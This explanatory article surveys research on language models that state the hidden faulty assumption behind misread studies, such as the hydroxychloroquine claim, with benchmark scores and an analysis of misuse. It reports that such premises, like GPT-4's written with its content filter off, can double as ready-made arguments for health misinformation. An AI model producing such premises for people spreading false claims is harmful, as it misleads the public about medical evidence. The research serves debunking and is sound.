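# Models that explain how scientific studies are misread: misuse risks and defensive value

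## What does it mean to misread a real study, and why is explaining the error risky?

People misrepresent a scientific study when they cite it as proof of a claim that it does not support. The study may be sound, but the step from its findings to the claim is wrong, and the person making the claim usually leaves that step unstated. Since 2024, a group of researchers around Max Glockner at the Technical University of Darmstadt has tested whether language models, programs that generate text, can state the missing step. The aim is defensive, since readers can reject a bad assumption once they see it written out. But the same sentence also fills the gap in the argument for the false claim, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could use it that way.

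Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intent. Disinformation means false claims that people spread to deceive. Misreading a study can lead to either.

### The hydroxychloroquine claim

*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) opens with the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study behind that claim, *Chloroquine is a potent inhibitor of SARS coronavirus infection and spread* (Vincent, Bergeron and colleagues, 2005), was published fifteen years before the pandemic. The researchers treated a line of primate cells with chloroquine, a malaria drug, and exposed them to the virus that caused the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, now called SARS-CoV-1. Treating the cells beforehand cut infection by 28%, 53% and 100% at doses of 0.1, 1 and 10 micromolar. The drug also inhibited infection by 90 to 94% at the highest doses when it was added after the cells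 were infected.

Vincent and colleagues concluded that tests in animals would be warranted. But they also wrote that chloroquine was "likely to have both prophylactic and therapeutic advantages", and their title does not mention cell cultures, so a hurried reader could have been misled.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many people misread the 2005 paper, a cell-culture study of chloroquine, as evidence about patients. Viral posts cited it as evidence that hydroxychloroquine, a derivative of chloroquine, "functions as both a cure and a vaccine", according to Science Feedback, an organisation that has scientists review public claims. In July 2020 the Houston physician Stella Immanuel said in a widely shared video that COVID-19 had a cure, and cited a 2005 study as her reason for starting to use the drug. By then the clinical evidence pointed the other way. Science Feedback's *Still no evidence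 that hydroxychloroquine can cure or prevent COVID-19* reports that the University of Oxford's Recovery trial had stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine because it did not help them, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had revoked the drug's emergency authorisation on 15 June. This kind of misreading continued after these findings. In a later review, Science Feedback addressed a claim that treated another paper, a 2014 screen of 290 drugs in cell cultures, as evidence about patients.

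### Taking the argument apart

Glockner and colleagues treat a claim like this as the conclusion of an argument with pieces missing. The argument starts from an *accurate premise*, the true finding on which the false claim builds. Here, that finding is that chloroquine reduced infection with the coronavirus. Other facts in the same study, the *publication context*, show why the claim does not follow. Each of these facts exposes a *reasoning gap* between what the study shows and what is claimed. Bridging the gap requires a false assumption, the *fallacious premise*, and the type of error in that assumption is its *fallacy class*.

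The hydroxychloroquine argument has three gaps. The original Missci illustration shows two of them. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives the full version of the argument, which includes the third. It also presents MissciPlus, a follow-up dataset that links each piece of the argument to passages from the original paper.

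| Publication context | Fallacious premise | Fallacy class |
|---|---|---|
| The experiments used cell cultures | What works in cultured cells works in people, because the human body consists of cells | Fallacy of composition |
| The virus was SARS-CoV-1 | SARS-CoV-2, the cause of COVID-19, behaves the same way as SARS-CoV-1 | False equivalence |
| The drug was chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine has the same effect as chloroquine | False equivalence |

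Missci has nine classes of fallacy. The fallacy of composition assumes that a whole has some property because one of its parts does. False equivalence treats two things as interchangeable because they share a trait. Other classes include hasty generalisation (too few observations), the biased sample, causal oversimplification, and the fallacy of exclusion (leaving out evidence against the conclusion). Missci's list leaves out personal attacks, straw men and appeals to emotion, which are common in propaganda but do not describe a faulty step from a study to a claim.

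*Verbalising* a fallacy means writing out the middle column. Naming only the class would not identify the error, because two of the three errors above share a class. A reader who learns only that the claim involves false equivalence does not know whether the error concerns the drug or the virus.

The formal model is short. Let P be a set of true premises, c a claim, and let ⇒ mean "supports". For a sound argument, P ⇒ c. For a misrepresented study, P ⇏ c: the true premises do not carry the claim. To reconstruct the argument, one adds a set of fallacious premises F, chosen so that

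P ∪ F ⇒ c.

In Missci, P contains only the accurate premise, and F needs at least one premise for every gap. Because the argument depends on every premise in F, showing that one of them is false is enough to debunk it. This removes the argument's support for the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. The analysis of the 2005 paper gives no reason to believe that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, but it took clinical trials to show that the drug does not help.

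Some unstated premises are true. Glockner and colleagues mention the claim that cucumbers kill lung cancer cells, which rests on a finding about a compound called cucurbitacin B. Connecting the claim to the finding requires the unstated but true premise that cucumbers contain the compound. The annotators who built the dataset recorded such premises separately.

### Where the model comes from

Glockner and colleagues took the idea from work on climate change. *Deconstructing climate misinformation to identify reasoning errors* (Cook, Ellerton and Kinkead, 2018) sets out a procedure for people with no training in climate science. The analyst identifies the claim, lays out its premises and conclusion, and decides whether the conclusion is meant to follow certainly or only probably. If it is meant to follow certainly but does not, the analyst looks for a hidden premise that would repair the argument.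 The analyst then checks whether any words change meaning partway through and whether the premises are true.

In one example from Cook and colleagues, the argument is that human activity isn't causing the current change in climate because it didn't cause a previous one. This is invalid as stated, but becomes valid with the added premise that whatever was not the cause in the past will not be the cause in the future. Few people would accept that premise once they saw it in writing, and they need no climate science to reject it. Cook and colleagues applied the procedure to 42 common claims and found faulty reasoning in every one. They meant the results as teaching material for what psychologists call inoculation, which is warning people of a misleading technique and refuting an example before they meet it in use.

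Missci uses a looser standard of support than Cook and colleagues, who considered only deductive arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. That standard suited the claims they examined, which were flat denials and so needed a guarantee. Biomedical studies hardly ever guarantee anything, so Glockner and colleagues accept strong inductive support, meaning premises that make the conclusion much more likely. This makes it harder to distinguish a fallacy from an ordinary generalisation. Reasoning from cells to people is a fallacy when the conclusion is "cure" and a normal part of drug research when the conclusion is "worth testing in animals". To exclude quibbles, the annotators recorded only gaps that professional fact-checkers had written about, so their lists are incomplete by design. For example, even with all three premises from the table, there is still a gap between "reduced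 infection" and "cure".

There is also often more than one way to fill a gap. A study found that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus hindered DNA repair, and people cited it as proof that COVID-19 vaccines do the same. A reader could reach that conclusion by assuming that the viral protein and the protein from the vaccine behave alike, which is false equivalence, or by saying "spike protein" without noticing that the phrase covers two things, which is ambiguity. Both answers count as correct in Missci. Glockner and colleagues compare the annotators' task to finding the "correct invalid reasoning".

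A reconstruction is therefore not a record of anyone's thoughts. Someone may have skimmed the 2005 paper, or read only a post about it, and never learned that the experiments used cell cultures. That person did not reason from cells to the human body. In Missci's terms, they committed the fallacy of exclusion by leaving out what they had not read. Immanuel's remark in the video that the study "says it works" is as consistent with this explanation as with the one in the table. Glockner and colleagues therefore define their target as the fallacies one would *need* to reach the claim from all the relevant content of the study. They base this on the principle of total evidence, which requires an inductive argument to take account of all the relevant evidence available. A model that performs this task well may therefore produce a more explicit argument than the claimant had.

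### How common are misread studies?

Good counts are scarce, and the available ones measure different things. The most direct comes from the construction of Missci, for which annotators reviewed 527 articles about inaccurate claims from HealthFeedback, Science Feedback's health section. They found at least one misrepresented scientific publication in 150 of the articles (28%). They probably missed some, because in a trial with two annotators per link, one annotator alone caught about 78% of the cases that the pair caught together. But the 28% is a share of what one organisation chose to check, and fact-checkers favour claims that are spreading fast and sound credible enough to need an answer. The figure shows that misrepresenting studies is a regular part of health misinformation, but it doesn't establish how common the practice is overall.

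A broader and more often quoted figure comes from the Reuters Institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* (2020). J. Scott Brennen and colleagues sorted 225 items that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading in the first three months of 2020. Of these, 59% twisted or reworked existing, often true, information, and 38% were entirely fabricated. The reworked items drew 87% of the social media interactions. However, this category is much wider than misread studies. It includes old photographs with new captions, which alone made up 24% of the sample, and medical advice attributed to someone's uncle.

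For *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues (2023) collected the web pages that Twitter users shared most while arguing about masks under posts by US governors. They then coded by hand every source that those pages cited. Pages for and against masks drew on much of the same scientific literature but handled it differently.

Beers and colleagues distinguish selective quotation, where each side picks the sentence that suits it from the same paper, from deceptive quotation. Their example of deceptive quotation involves a review that found no significant difference between N95 respirators and surgical masks in preventing influenza. Three anti-mask websites quoted the "no difference" sentence so that it seemed to compare masks with nothing. In Missci's terms, the sentence is an accurate premise, the comparison between two kinds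 of mask is the publication context, and the reader supplies the fallacious premise. Papers in the anti-mask group collected about 124,000 favourable shares through such pages, against 76,000 for the pro-mask group. As Beers and colleagues note, people who argue under governors' posts are unusual, so the ratio is weak evidence about the wider public.

Distortion also begins closer to the research, in press releases. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) restates the findings of two earlier research teams, which compared press releases with the papers they announced and found exaggerated claims in a third of the releases and exaggerated advice in 40%. Most of these exaggerations are milder than the hydroxychloroquine case.

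Larger and more recent datasets do not settle the matter, because researchers usually count a post as misinformation when it links to a website with a poor reputation. *False memories to fake news* (2026) criticises this practice. By that test, a post that links to the 2005 paper in *Virology Journal* and announces a cure would not count as misinformation. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets*, rated the links in some 407 million tweets and found that 45% of the roughly 1.2 million users who shared scientific publications also shared unreliable content. These ratings do not measure how often those users got the science wrong.

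### What the researchers say about the danger

Research or a tool is *dual-use* when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The case for the beneficial use rests on studies of debunking, which means correcting a false claim after people have encountered it. Glockner and colleagues conclude from those studies that a good correction explains why people thought the claim was true as well as why it is not. That explanation has to contain the fallacious premise. If the sentence about the human body consisting of cells is printed without the heading "fallacy", it no longer corrects the claim and instead gives readers a reason to believe in the cure.

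Both Missci and MissciPlus come with an ethics statement that addresses this, and the statements make four separate claims.

First, misuse is possible. In the Missci statement, Glockner and colleagues call their objective "ethically uncritical and beneficial to society", but concede that fallacious reasoning written by a model "may also be misused by malicious actors". The MissciPlus statement is more specific. Its "Dual Use" paragraph warns that putting fallacious reasoning into words is something people could use to draw incorrect conclusions from real studies. Neither statement describes who the attacker might be or how much they would gain.

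The second claim, that generating misinformation is necessary, appears only in the later statement. For Missci, the argument was that generating fallacies in a controlled setting "can be used for good". For MissciPlus, Glockner and colleagues write that generating misinformation, or parts of it, always poses a risk but is "unavoidable to build resilience against real-world misinformation". They do not say whose resilience they mean. They could mean readers, who learn to spot a bad argument, or detection software, which learns from examples.

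Third, both statements cite as precedent earlier projects that generated false or fallacious text for defensive purposes. One is Grover, a 2019 model by Rowan Zellers and colleagues that could both write and detect fake news. Two others generated training data. The MissciPlus statement also cites Missci as a precedent.

The last claim is that the outputs of models derived from MissciPlus serve research only and "under no circumstances must be considered accurate without consulting experts in the field". The Missci paper includes a similar restriction among its limitations, saying that nobody should apply the tested models, or models derived from the dataset in its present form, directly in the real world. Its discussion of responsible use adds that people who run such a system should ideally have expertise in the subject. In the Missci experiments, Glockner and colleagues asked the models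 to explain the mismatch between study and claim and leave the reader to decide whether the claim was true.

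## How do models state the faulty reasoning, and how well?

Nobody appears to have published a score for how well language models from 2025 or 2026 state the false assumption behind a misread study. The closest recent test, *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, August 2026), had three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, judge 84 false health claims against the studies cited for them and explain their verdicts. GPT-5 rejected about three quarters of the claims when it had the full study and detailed instructions. But for only about a third of the claims, its explanation matched an error that human fact-checkers had pointed out.

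Explaining why a claim fails is also a different task from writing the assumption that would make it succeed. The only scores for writing the assumption come from Missci and MissciPlus, which tested only older models such as GPT-4.

### How the researchers built Missci

Glockner and colleagues collected their 527 HealthFeedback articles up to January 2023, leaving out any about accurate claims. Few of the links in a fact-checking article lead to the study that the claim misuses, so the researchers kept only links to scientific publishers and to domains such as government and university sites, which left 8,695 links. Annotators with a background in biology or linguistics then read each link in context and decided whether it led to a misrepresented publication. They found 208 links (2.4%) that did. Another 425 led to studies that people could have misused in the same way but had not.

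Next, at least two annotators independently reconstructed each argument. They wrote out every part of it and had to justify each fallacy with a statement from the fact-checkers' article. They did not have to read the study itself. One annotator merged the versions, and an author checked the result.

After the team combined duplicates and dropped nine arguments that did not work out, 184 arguments remained, most of them about COVID-19. They contain 435 *reasoning lines*, each covering one gap. An argument has one to five lines, 2.4 on average. The true number of gaps is probably higher, since a single annotator found only 72.5% of the lines in the merged version.

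Each fallacious premise belongs to one of nine classes. The shares in the table come from *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025), which counted the classes in the Missci test set.

| Fallacy class | The error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacy of exclusion | Leaving out relevant evidence against the conclusion | 27.5% |
| False equivalence | Treating two things as the same because they share a trait | 18.7% |
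| Causal oversimplification | Taking a correlation for a cause, or one cause for the only cause | 16.1% |
| Ambiguity | Using an unclear phrase, or one word in two senses | 9.7% |
| Biased sample | Judging a population by an unrepresentative group | 8.1% |
| Division or composition | Assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole, or the reverse | 7.3% |
| Hasty generalisation | Judging a population by too few cases | 7.0% |
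| False dilemma | Presenting two options as the only ones, or as ruling each other out | 4.2% |
| Impossible expectations | Rejecting a realistic solution because it is not perfect | 1.3% |

The fallacy of exclusion comes first partly because every publication context is evidence that the claim ignores, so an annotator could defend this label for nearly every gap. Annotators were instructed to prefer a more specific class, but they fell back on exclusion when nothing else fitted. In some cases it is the only good description. One claim was that spike proteins induced by RNA vaccines can damage blood vessels, and it cited a study whose authors had concluded that vaccination could protect against such damage. The only way to get from that study to the claim is to ignore what the authors wrote.

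### What the model has to do

The model works on one gap at a time. It receives the claim, the accurate premise and one piece of publication context, such as the fact that the chloroquine experiments used cell cultures. It must then write the fallacious premise and name its class. If it produces several candidates, it ranks them.

The prompt presents this as an argument in which Premise 1 is the finding, Premise 2 is the context that counts against the claim, Premise 3 is blank, and the claim is the conclusion. In trials on 30 arguments set aside for testing prompts, the most successful wording told the model not to repeat the other parts and to make Premise 3 "robustly support the claim". The model therefore has to argue for the false claim as well as it can and then label the fallacy. The researchers ran GPT-4 with its content filter off.

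The prompts also describe the nine classes using definitions, toy examples, logical forms or a mixture of these. A logical form is a template, such as "A is part of B and has property X, so B has property X" for the fallacy of composition. The models were given no solved cases from the dataset.

Glockner and colleagues use two main scores. P@1, or precision at one, is the share of gaps for which the model's first choice of class is acceptable. Let *n* be the number of gaps, *Gᵢ* the set of classes that the annotators accepted for gap *i*, and *gᵢ* the class that the model ranks first. Then

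P@1 = (number of gaps where *gᵢ* ∈ *Gᵢ*) / *n*.

Arg@1 is the share of arguments in which the model gets at least one gap right, since one exposed fallacy is enough to reject an argument.

Suppose a model answers "false equivalence" for all three gaps in the hydroxychloroquine argument. The label is right for the virus and the drug but wrong for the cell cultures. That counts as two hits out of three towards P@1 and a full success for Arg@1. Neither score depends on the premise the model wrote, so a model could get full marks with a nonsensical premise and the right label.

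### The 2024 results

The test set has 154 arguments with 363 gaps. The table gives the scores for GPT-4 and for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download.

| Model and prompt | P@1 | Arg@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.131 | 0.264 |
| LLaMA 2, definitions | 0.223 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4, logical forms | 0.292 | 0.526 |
| GPT-4, definitions | 0.317 | 0.571 |

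These results are out of date because they describe models from 2023. GPT-4 also ran only with the prompts that had worked best for LLaMA 2, so it might have done somewhat better with prompts chosen for it. GPT-4 still clearly outperformed LLaMA 2, but it named an acceptable class for fewer than one in three gaps.

Scores rise when the model can make several guesses. GPT-4 found an acceptable class for at least one gap in 89% of arguments when any of its first six answers could count. This test is lenient, because a model that names six of the nine classes will seldom miss every gap in an argument.

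In a second experiment, Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 the annotators' fallacious premise and asked only for its class. Accuracy rose to between 74% and 77%, depending on the prompt, so labelling the faulty step is fairly easy once someone has written it down. Writing the premise itself also seems to help GPT-4 name the class, since its P@1 was 0.317 when it did both and 0.267 when it only named the class. LLaMA 2 scored lower when it had to write the premise (0.223 against 0.248), probably because the premises it wrote were poor.

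### Were the written premises any good?

Software cannot easily judge how well a model states the faulty reasoning. Glockner and colleagues tried four automatic measures that compare the model's premise with the annotators' premise. On one, BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning, GPT-4 scored 0.619, while a dummy system that just repeated the claim scored 0.611. The best of the four had a correlation of only 0.209 with human judgement.

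The researchers themselves read 240 outputs, 60 for each combination of the two models and two prompts, without knowing which model or prompt had produced each one. In each group of 60, half the outputs had a class that the annotators accepted. For each output, the researchers judged whether the premise was *applicable*, meaning that it bridged the gap, and whether it committed the fallacy that the model had named.

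GPT-4 with logical forms did best. The researchers estimated that it wrote an applicable premise in 86.7% of cases and also named the right class for that premise in 50.3%. For GPT-4 with definitions, the estimates were 67.4% and 48.1%. LLaMA 2 reached at most 23.3% and 10.7%, and it often repeated parts of its input.

The percentages are estimates because the sample had a higher share of correctly classified outputs than the models normally produce, and the researchers weighted the two halves to correct for this. The raw counts for GPT-4 with logical forms were 51 and 37 out of 60. Applying the published formula to those counts gives about 84% and 51%, so the paper's figures seem to contain a small error, which makes little difference to the result.

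In 30 of GPT-4's outputs with logical forms, the annotators did not accept the class it had named, but in 25 of those 30 the premise was still applicable. GPT-4 could therefore usually supply the missing step even when it could not correctly identify what was wrong with it, an ability that P@1 badly understates. This pattern is more concerning for misuse than the reverse would be, because the premise supports the false claim, while the label warns the reader.

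The researchers judged whether a premise filled the gap in the argument but did not test whether anyone would believe it, so an applicable premise is not necessarily a convincing one. One claim was that marijuana makes brain cells grow in people, based on a study in which a synthetic compound had that effect in mice. The annotators' premise was that mice and humans are both mammals. The evaluation covered only GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, and one of them wrote a longer version of the same leap, with details about the compound and the hippocampus. The researchers counted the two premises as the same reasoning.

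In another case, the claim was that fluoride in toothpaste harms the pineal gland, a small gland in the brain, and the study's subjects were elderly. The annotators' premise generalized the result from the elderly to everyone, while the model's premise was that the fluoride in the gland comes from toothpaste. The claim arguably needs both assumptions. Such cases help explain why only 68 of the 240 premises matched the annotators' reasoning. Other premises plainly failed, such as one that efforts to combat climate change make the weather warmer, which did not support the claim in question.

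### From paraphrases to the original papers

Missci makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where a system would have only the paper. Its publication contexts paraphrase articles that fact-checkers wrote to show lay readers why a study does not support a claim, so they tend to identify the problem directly.

The 2005 chloroquine study illustrates the difference. Missci's paraphrase states that the study used cell cultures. One of the matching passages in the paper describes infecting "Vero E6 cells", adding chloroquine at various concentrations, incubating the cells for another 16 to 18 hours and looking for virus antigens. To spot the gap from this passage, a reader has to know that these are cells in a dish and then work out why that matters for a claim about a cure.

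For MissciPlus, Glockner and colleagues used the arguments whose studies were available in full through PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. A program selected promising passages from each paper, and two biology students judged whether each passage conveyed the paraphrased information. MissciPlus covers 114 arguments and has 2,257 annotated links between paraphrases and passages. For 28% of the publication contexts, the students found no single passage that conveyed the same information. Some information that a fact-checker can state in one sentence is spread across a paper or follows only from the paper as a whole.

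MissciPlus splits the work into three subtasks.

The model has to find the passage that contains the accurate premise. Picking at random among the annotated passages is right 36% of the time. Always picking the earliest one is right 48% of the time, which suggests that people who misuse a study often rely on its opening pages. GPT-4 reached 74.2%, and Llama 3, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, reached 72.9%.

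**Finding the undermining passages.** The model searches the whole paper for passages that expose a gap. This search is harder to define because a sentence about cell cultures, for example, undermines a claim only if the claim is about people. The best method, INSTRUCTOR, ranks passages by similarity of meaning. It ranked an undermining passage first for 65.2% of claims, and its top ten passages covered 61.3% of the gaps. It probably did this without identifying what was damaging about the passages, since much of its advantage came from those that also contained the supporting finding and so resembled the claim. Models trained for fact-checking ranked an undermining passage first for only 33% to 46% of claims. The researchers did not test large language models on this subtask.

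To reconstruct the argument, the model receives the correct passages, as if the first two steps had gone perfectly, and returns up to five fallacious premises, each with its class. Since two gaps in one argument can share a class, Glockner and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 to decide whether a premise bridges the same gap as the annotators' premise. It agreed with human judgements 79.8% of the time. The main score is R@5, the share of annotated gaps that the model's five answers cover. Arg@1 is also more lenient here, since any of the five answers can earn credit for an argument, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

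The researchers also ran the same models on the paraphrases to measure the effect of real passages. The table shows the scores with the fullest prompt, which contained definitions, logical forms and examples.

| Model | R@5, paraphrases | R@5, real passages | Arg@1, paraphrases | Arg@1, real passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.277 | 0.226 | 0.552 | 0.476 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.248 | 0.165 | 0.512 | 0.361 |
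| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.332 | 0.224 | 0.619 | 0.452 |

Glockner and colleagues call the drop for Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo marginal, which seems to understate it. GPT-4 Turbo lost about a third of its recall with this prompt. Even with its best prompt for each kind of text, its R@5 fell from 0.332 to 0.252.

When only the classes are counted, not the premises, GPT-4 Turbo's recall with the fullest prompt hardly changed, going from 0.486 to 0.458. It still named kinds of error that were present in the argument, but the premises it wrote matched the actual gaps less often. Some of this may be noise from the automatic judge, which is wrong about one time in five.

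The models covered fewer of the gaps when they were given longer input. Llama 3 covered 22.6% when it was given the passages one at a time and 19.9% when it was given them all together. GPT-3.5 covered 16.5% and 8.9%, respectively. The models were given the right passages in every case, so a complete system that used the same models but had to find the passages itself would presumably have done worse.

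### How newer models do

The August 2026 test used the 84 test claims from MissciPlus. Besides GPT-5, Ghafoor and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with public weights. They split each explanation into units, each with some study context, a finding, a reason the claim doesn't follow, and a fallacy class from Missci's list. A unit matched the experts if it had the same class and roughly the same content as a unit from HealthFeedback's review.

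Units that did not match could still pass. They had to be true to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to show that the claim was incorrect. These are the results with the full study and the detailed prompt:

| Model | Claims judged incorrect | Units matching the experts | Units accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 10.2% | 80.3% |
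| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 11.9% | 86.9% |

The last two columns cover only explanations in which the model had already judged the claim incorrect. Most of the reasoning in them was acceptable but differed from the experts'.

A model can describe faulty reasoning well and still match the experts' labels poorly. In one hydroxychloroquine case, the expert reference contained only a hasty generalisation, which the model found, adding a fallacy of exclusion. Missci's annotators, who also worked from HealthFeedback's articles, had described the hydroxychloroquine argument as one fallacy of composition and two false equivalences. If people and programs can label the same kind of mistake so differently, a test that requires the same label will reject many good answers.

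The high acceptance rates also deserve some caution. GPT-5 converted the explanations into units, and the three models under test also judged relevance and sufficiency. One researcher, who knew which model had written each explanation, re-checked the units that had failed the comparison with the study. The re-check raised the share of Qwen3-32B's units counted as true to the study from 49.6% to 81.1%.

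The verdicts depended heavily on the instructions. With a short prompt and the full study, GPT-5 labelled only 32.5% of the claims incorrect. The detailed prompt, which told it to summarise the study, interpret the claim and compare the two before deciding, more than doubled that share. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 19.8% to 44.6%. All three models did better still with no study at all, which suggests that they had already learned in training that many of these claims were false. HealthFeedback's reviews are public and may well have been in the training data. The models labelled 70% to 80% of ten claims from 2025 and 2026 incorrect, but ten claims are too few to show whether earlier exposure explains the results.

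Models look much stronger on a related test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes MisCiteBench, a set of 6,350 expert-validated faulty citations from 254 fields. Verification was nearly perfect when the cited paper was accessible, and 66% to 80% accurate when it was behind a paywall. Models may do better here than on the health claims because the faulty citations are easier to catch. MisCiteBench also tests whether models can tell that a citation is wrong, while in Missci they must supply the reasoning that would make it seem right.

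In newer work on Missci, Poliakov and Shvai trained several small models on examples that a larger model had written, then gave them the annotators' premise and asked for its fallacy class. The best was Mistral Small 3.2, which is small enough to train on a laptop and had an F1 score of 0.718. F1 combines how many cases of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class, averaged here over the nine classes. Poliakov and Shvai compare this with 0.649 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reached 0.682 with a better prompt in the original experiments. On plain accuracy the two models are about level, at 76.2% for Mistral and 77.1% for GPT-4.

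It's less clear what the small models learned. After training, the F1 score of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 rose from 0.110 to 0.954 on the fallacy of exclusion but fell from 0.614 to 0.479 on false equivalence. The model that wrote the training examples was instructed to structure them like the real ones, so part of the gain may come from familiar phrasing. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) found a related problem in other fallacy datasets, where their classifiers learned which pattern of argument a text followed, such as an appeal to an expert, but not whether the text misused it. They did not examine Missci, but it has the same weakness in that every argument in it is fallacious.

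Writing the fallacious premise is the ability that raises the question of misuse, and it is the only one without a recent score. Some indirect evidence comes from Poliakov and Shvai, who used GPT-5 to write the 901 fallacies in their final training set, each with a context and a class, from passages in the misrepresented papers. Small models improved after training on these fallacies, whereas a control model trained on meaningless filler text got slightly worse, so the fallacies must have had something in common with real ones. But Poliakov and Shvai did not evaluate the premises themselves, and no health professional reviewed them. It is unknown how many would pass the test that GPT-4's premises passed 51 times out of 60.

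## What could someone spreading misinformation gain from such a model?

A model that writes fallacious premises could help an attacker, meaning someone who spreads falsehoods on purpose. It could supply a reason to believe a false claim already circulating, draw new false claims from a paper, or increase the amount of misleading text. In the Missci and MissciPlus experiments, models only supplied reasons for existing claims. They didn't choose an audience, tailor their style to it or distribute anything.

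### Reasons to believe an existing claim

The fallacious premise that a model writes for Missci is a sentence that an attacker could copy as it stands.

How much the model would help an attacker depends on what the audience knows. A post can cite the 2005 chloroquine paper without mentioning that the experiments used cell cultures. Readers who don't know this see no gap in the argument. Telling them that the human body consists of cells would only draw attention to the problem. That statement becomes useful once someone replies that the researchers never gave the drug to a patient. An attacker would therefore probably gain more from the model in a comment thread or a long conversation than in a headline.

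The attacker also has to find a paper that can be made to fit the claim, and neither Missci nor MissciPlus involves searching the literature for one. Missci pairs each claim with the study that people had already cited for it, and the searches in MissciPlus cover only passages within that study. The model's output also lacks the story or tone that might make a post spread.

People were misreading studies long before they had models to help them. Glockner and colleagues stopped collecting fact-checking articles for Missci in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so people almost certainly produced most of the misreadings in it without a chatbot.

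### New false claims from a paper

The Missci task doesn't require a model to come up with a false claim. Ordinary chatbots can do that by accident when asked to summarise a study.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened the conclusions by turning a result about particular participants into a statement about a whole category of people, moving a finding from the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

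According to one of the abstracts, weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts, although 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries of medical abstracts drew broad conclusions, compared with 20 of the abstracts themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared GPT-4's and newer models' summaries of the full articles with experts' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest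 of medical research. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

These figures don't measure how often chatbots produce misinformation, because a change of tense was enough to count and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusion was justified. But the sweeping statements can still mislead. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) note that models often adopt scientists' habit of writing sentences without numbers, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Readers can overgeneralise from them, especially when different audiences understand them differently.

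Abstracts may also overstate findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an OpenAI model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. A model given only the abstract could therefore overstate a finding even if it summarised the abstract faithfully.

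Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from early 2025 and before, but current models have a related fault. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6-Astra, whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which the models had not seen in training and could not find in their searches. The models described a cited paper as settling or nearly settling the question in 43 cases, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 descriptions, so they could usually recognise the overstatements that appeared in their ordinary answers.

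Zyskind's questions concern novelty in computer science, so the error rate doesn't carry over to health claims. There is older evidence on health claims from the MissciPlus dataset. Glockner and colleagues asked four models whether the dataset's false claims were true. The models accepted at most 8% of the claims without any study to consult, but between 24% and 44% when given the relevant passages from the misrepresented papers. GPT-4 went from 4% to 27%. The models made the same mistake as the people who had first misread the papers, though nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone.

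An attacker who wants a new false claim can often start with an ordinary summary of a study and keep whatever exaggeration it contains. Someone who posts the same summary in good faith can start the same misreading.

### More text

Someone spreading misinformation could produce text in bulk with any language model, so this gain doesn't depend on one that specialises in fallacies. It is also unclear how much the extra text would help them if nobody reads it.

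The largest experiments on the subject suggest that language models are more persuasive when they present more apparent facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. The models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues, and the researchers compared the resulting opinions with those of a control group. On average, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion.

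Models that relied most heavily on facts and evidence were more persuasive but often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, persuasion fell by a statistically insignificant 0.73 points. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

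A model built for MissciPlus returns at most five premises about one paper. The most persuasive combinations that Hackenburg and colleagues identified produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation. To produce that many, an attacker would have to combine many studies and facts, which a general chatbot already does.

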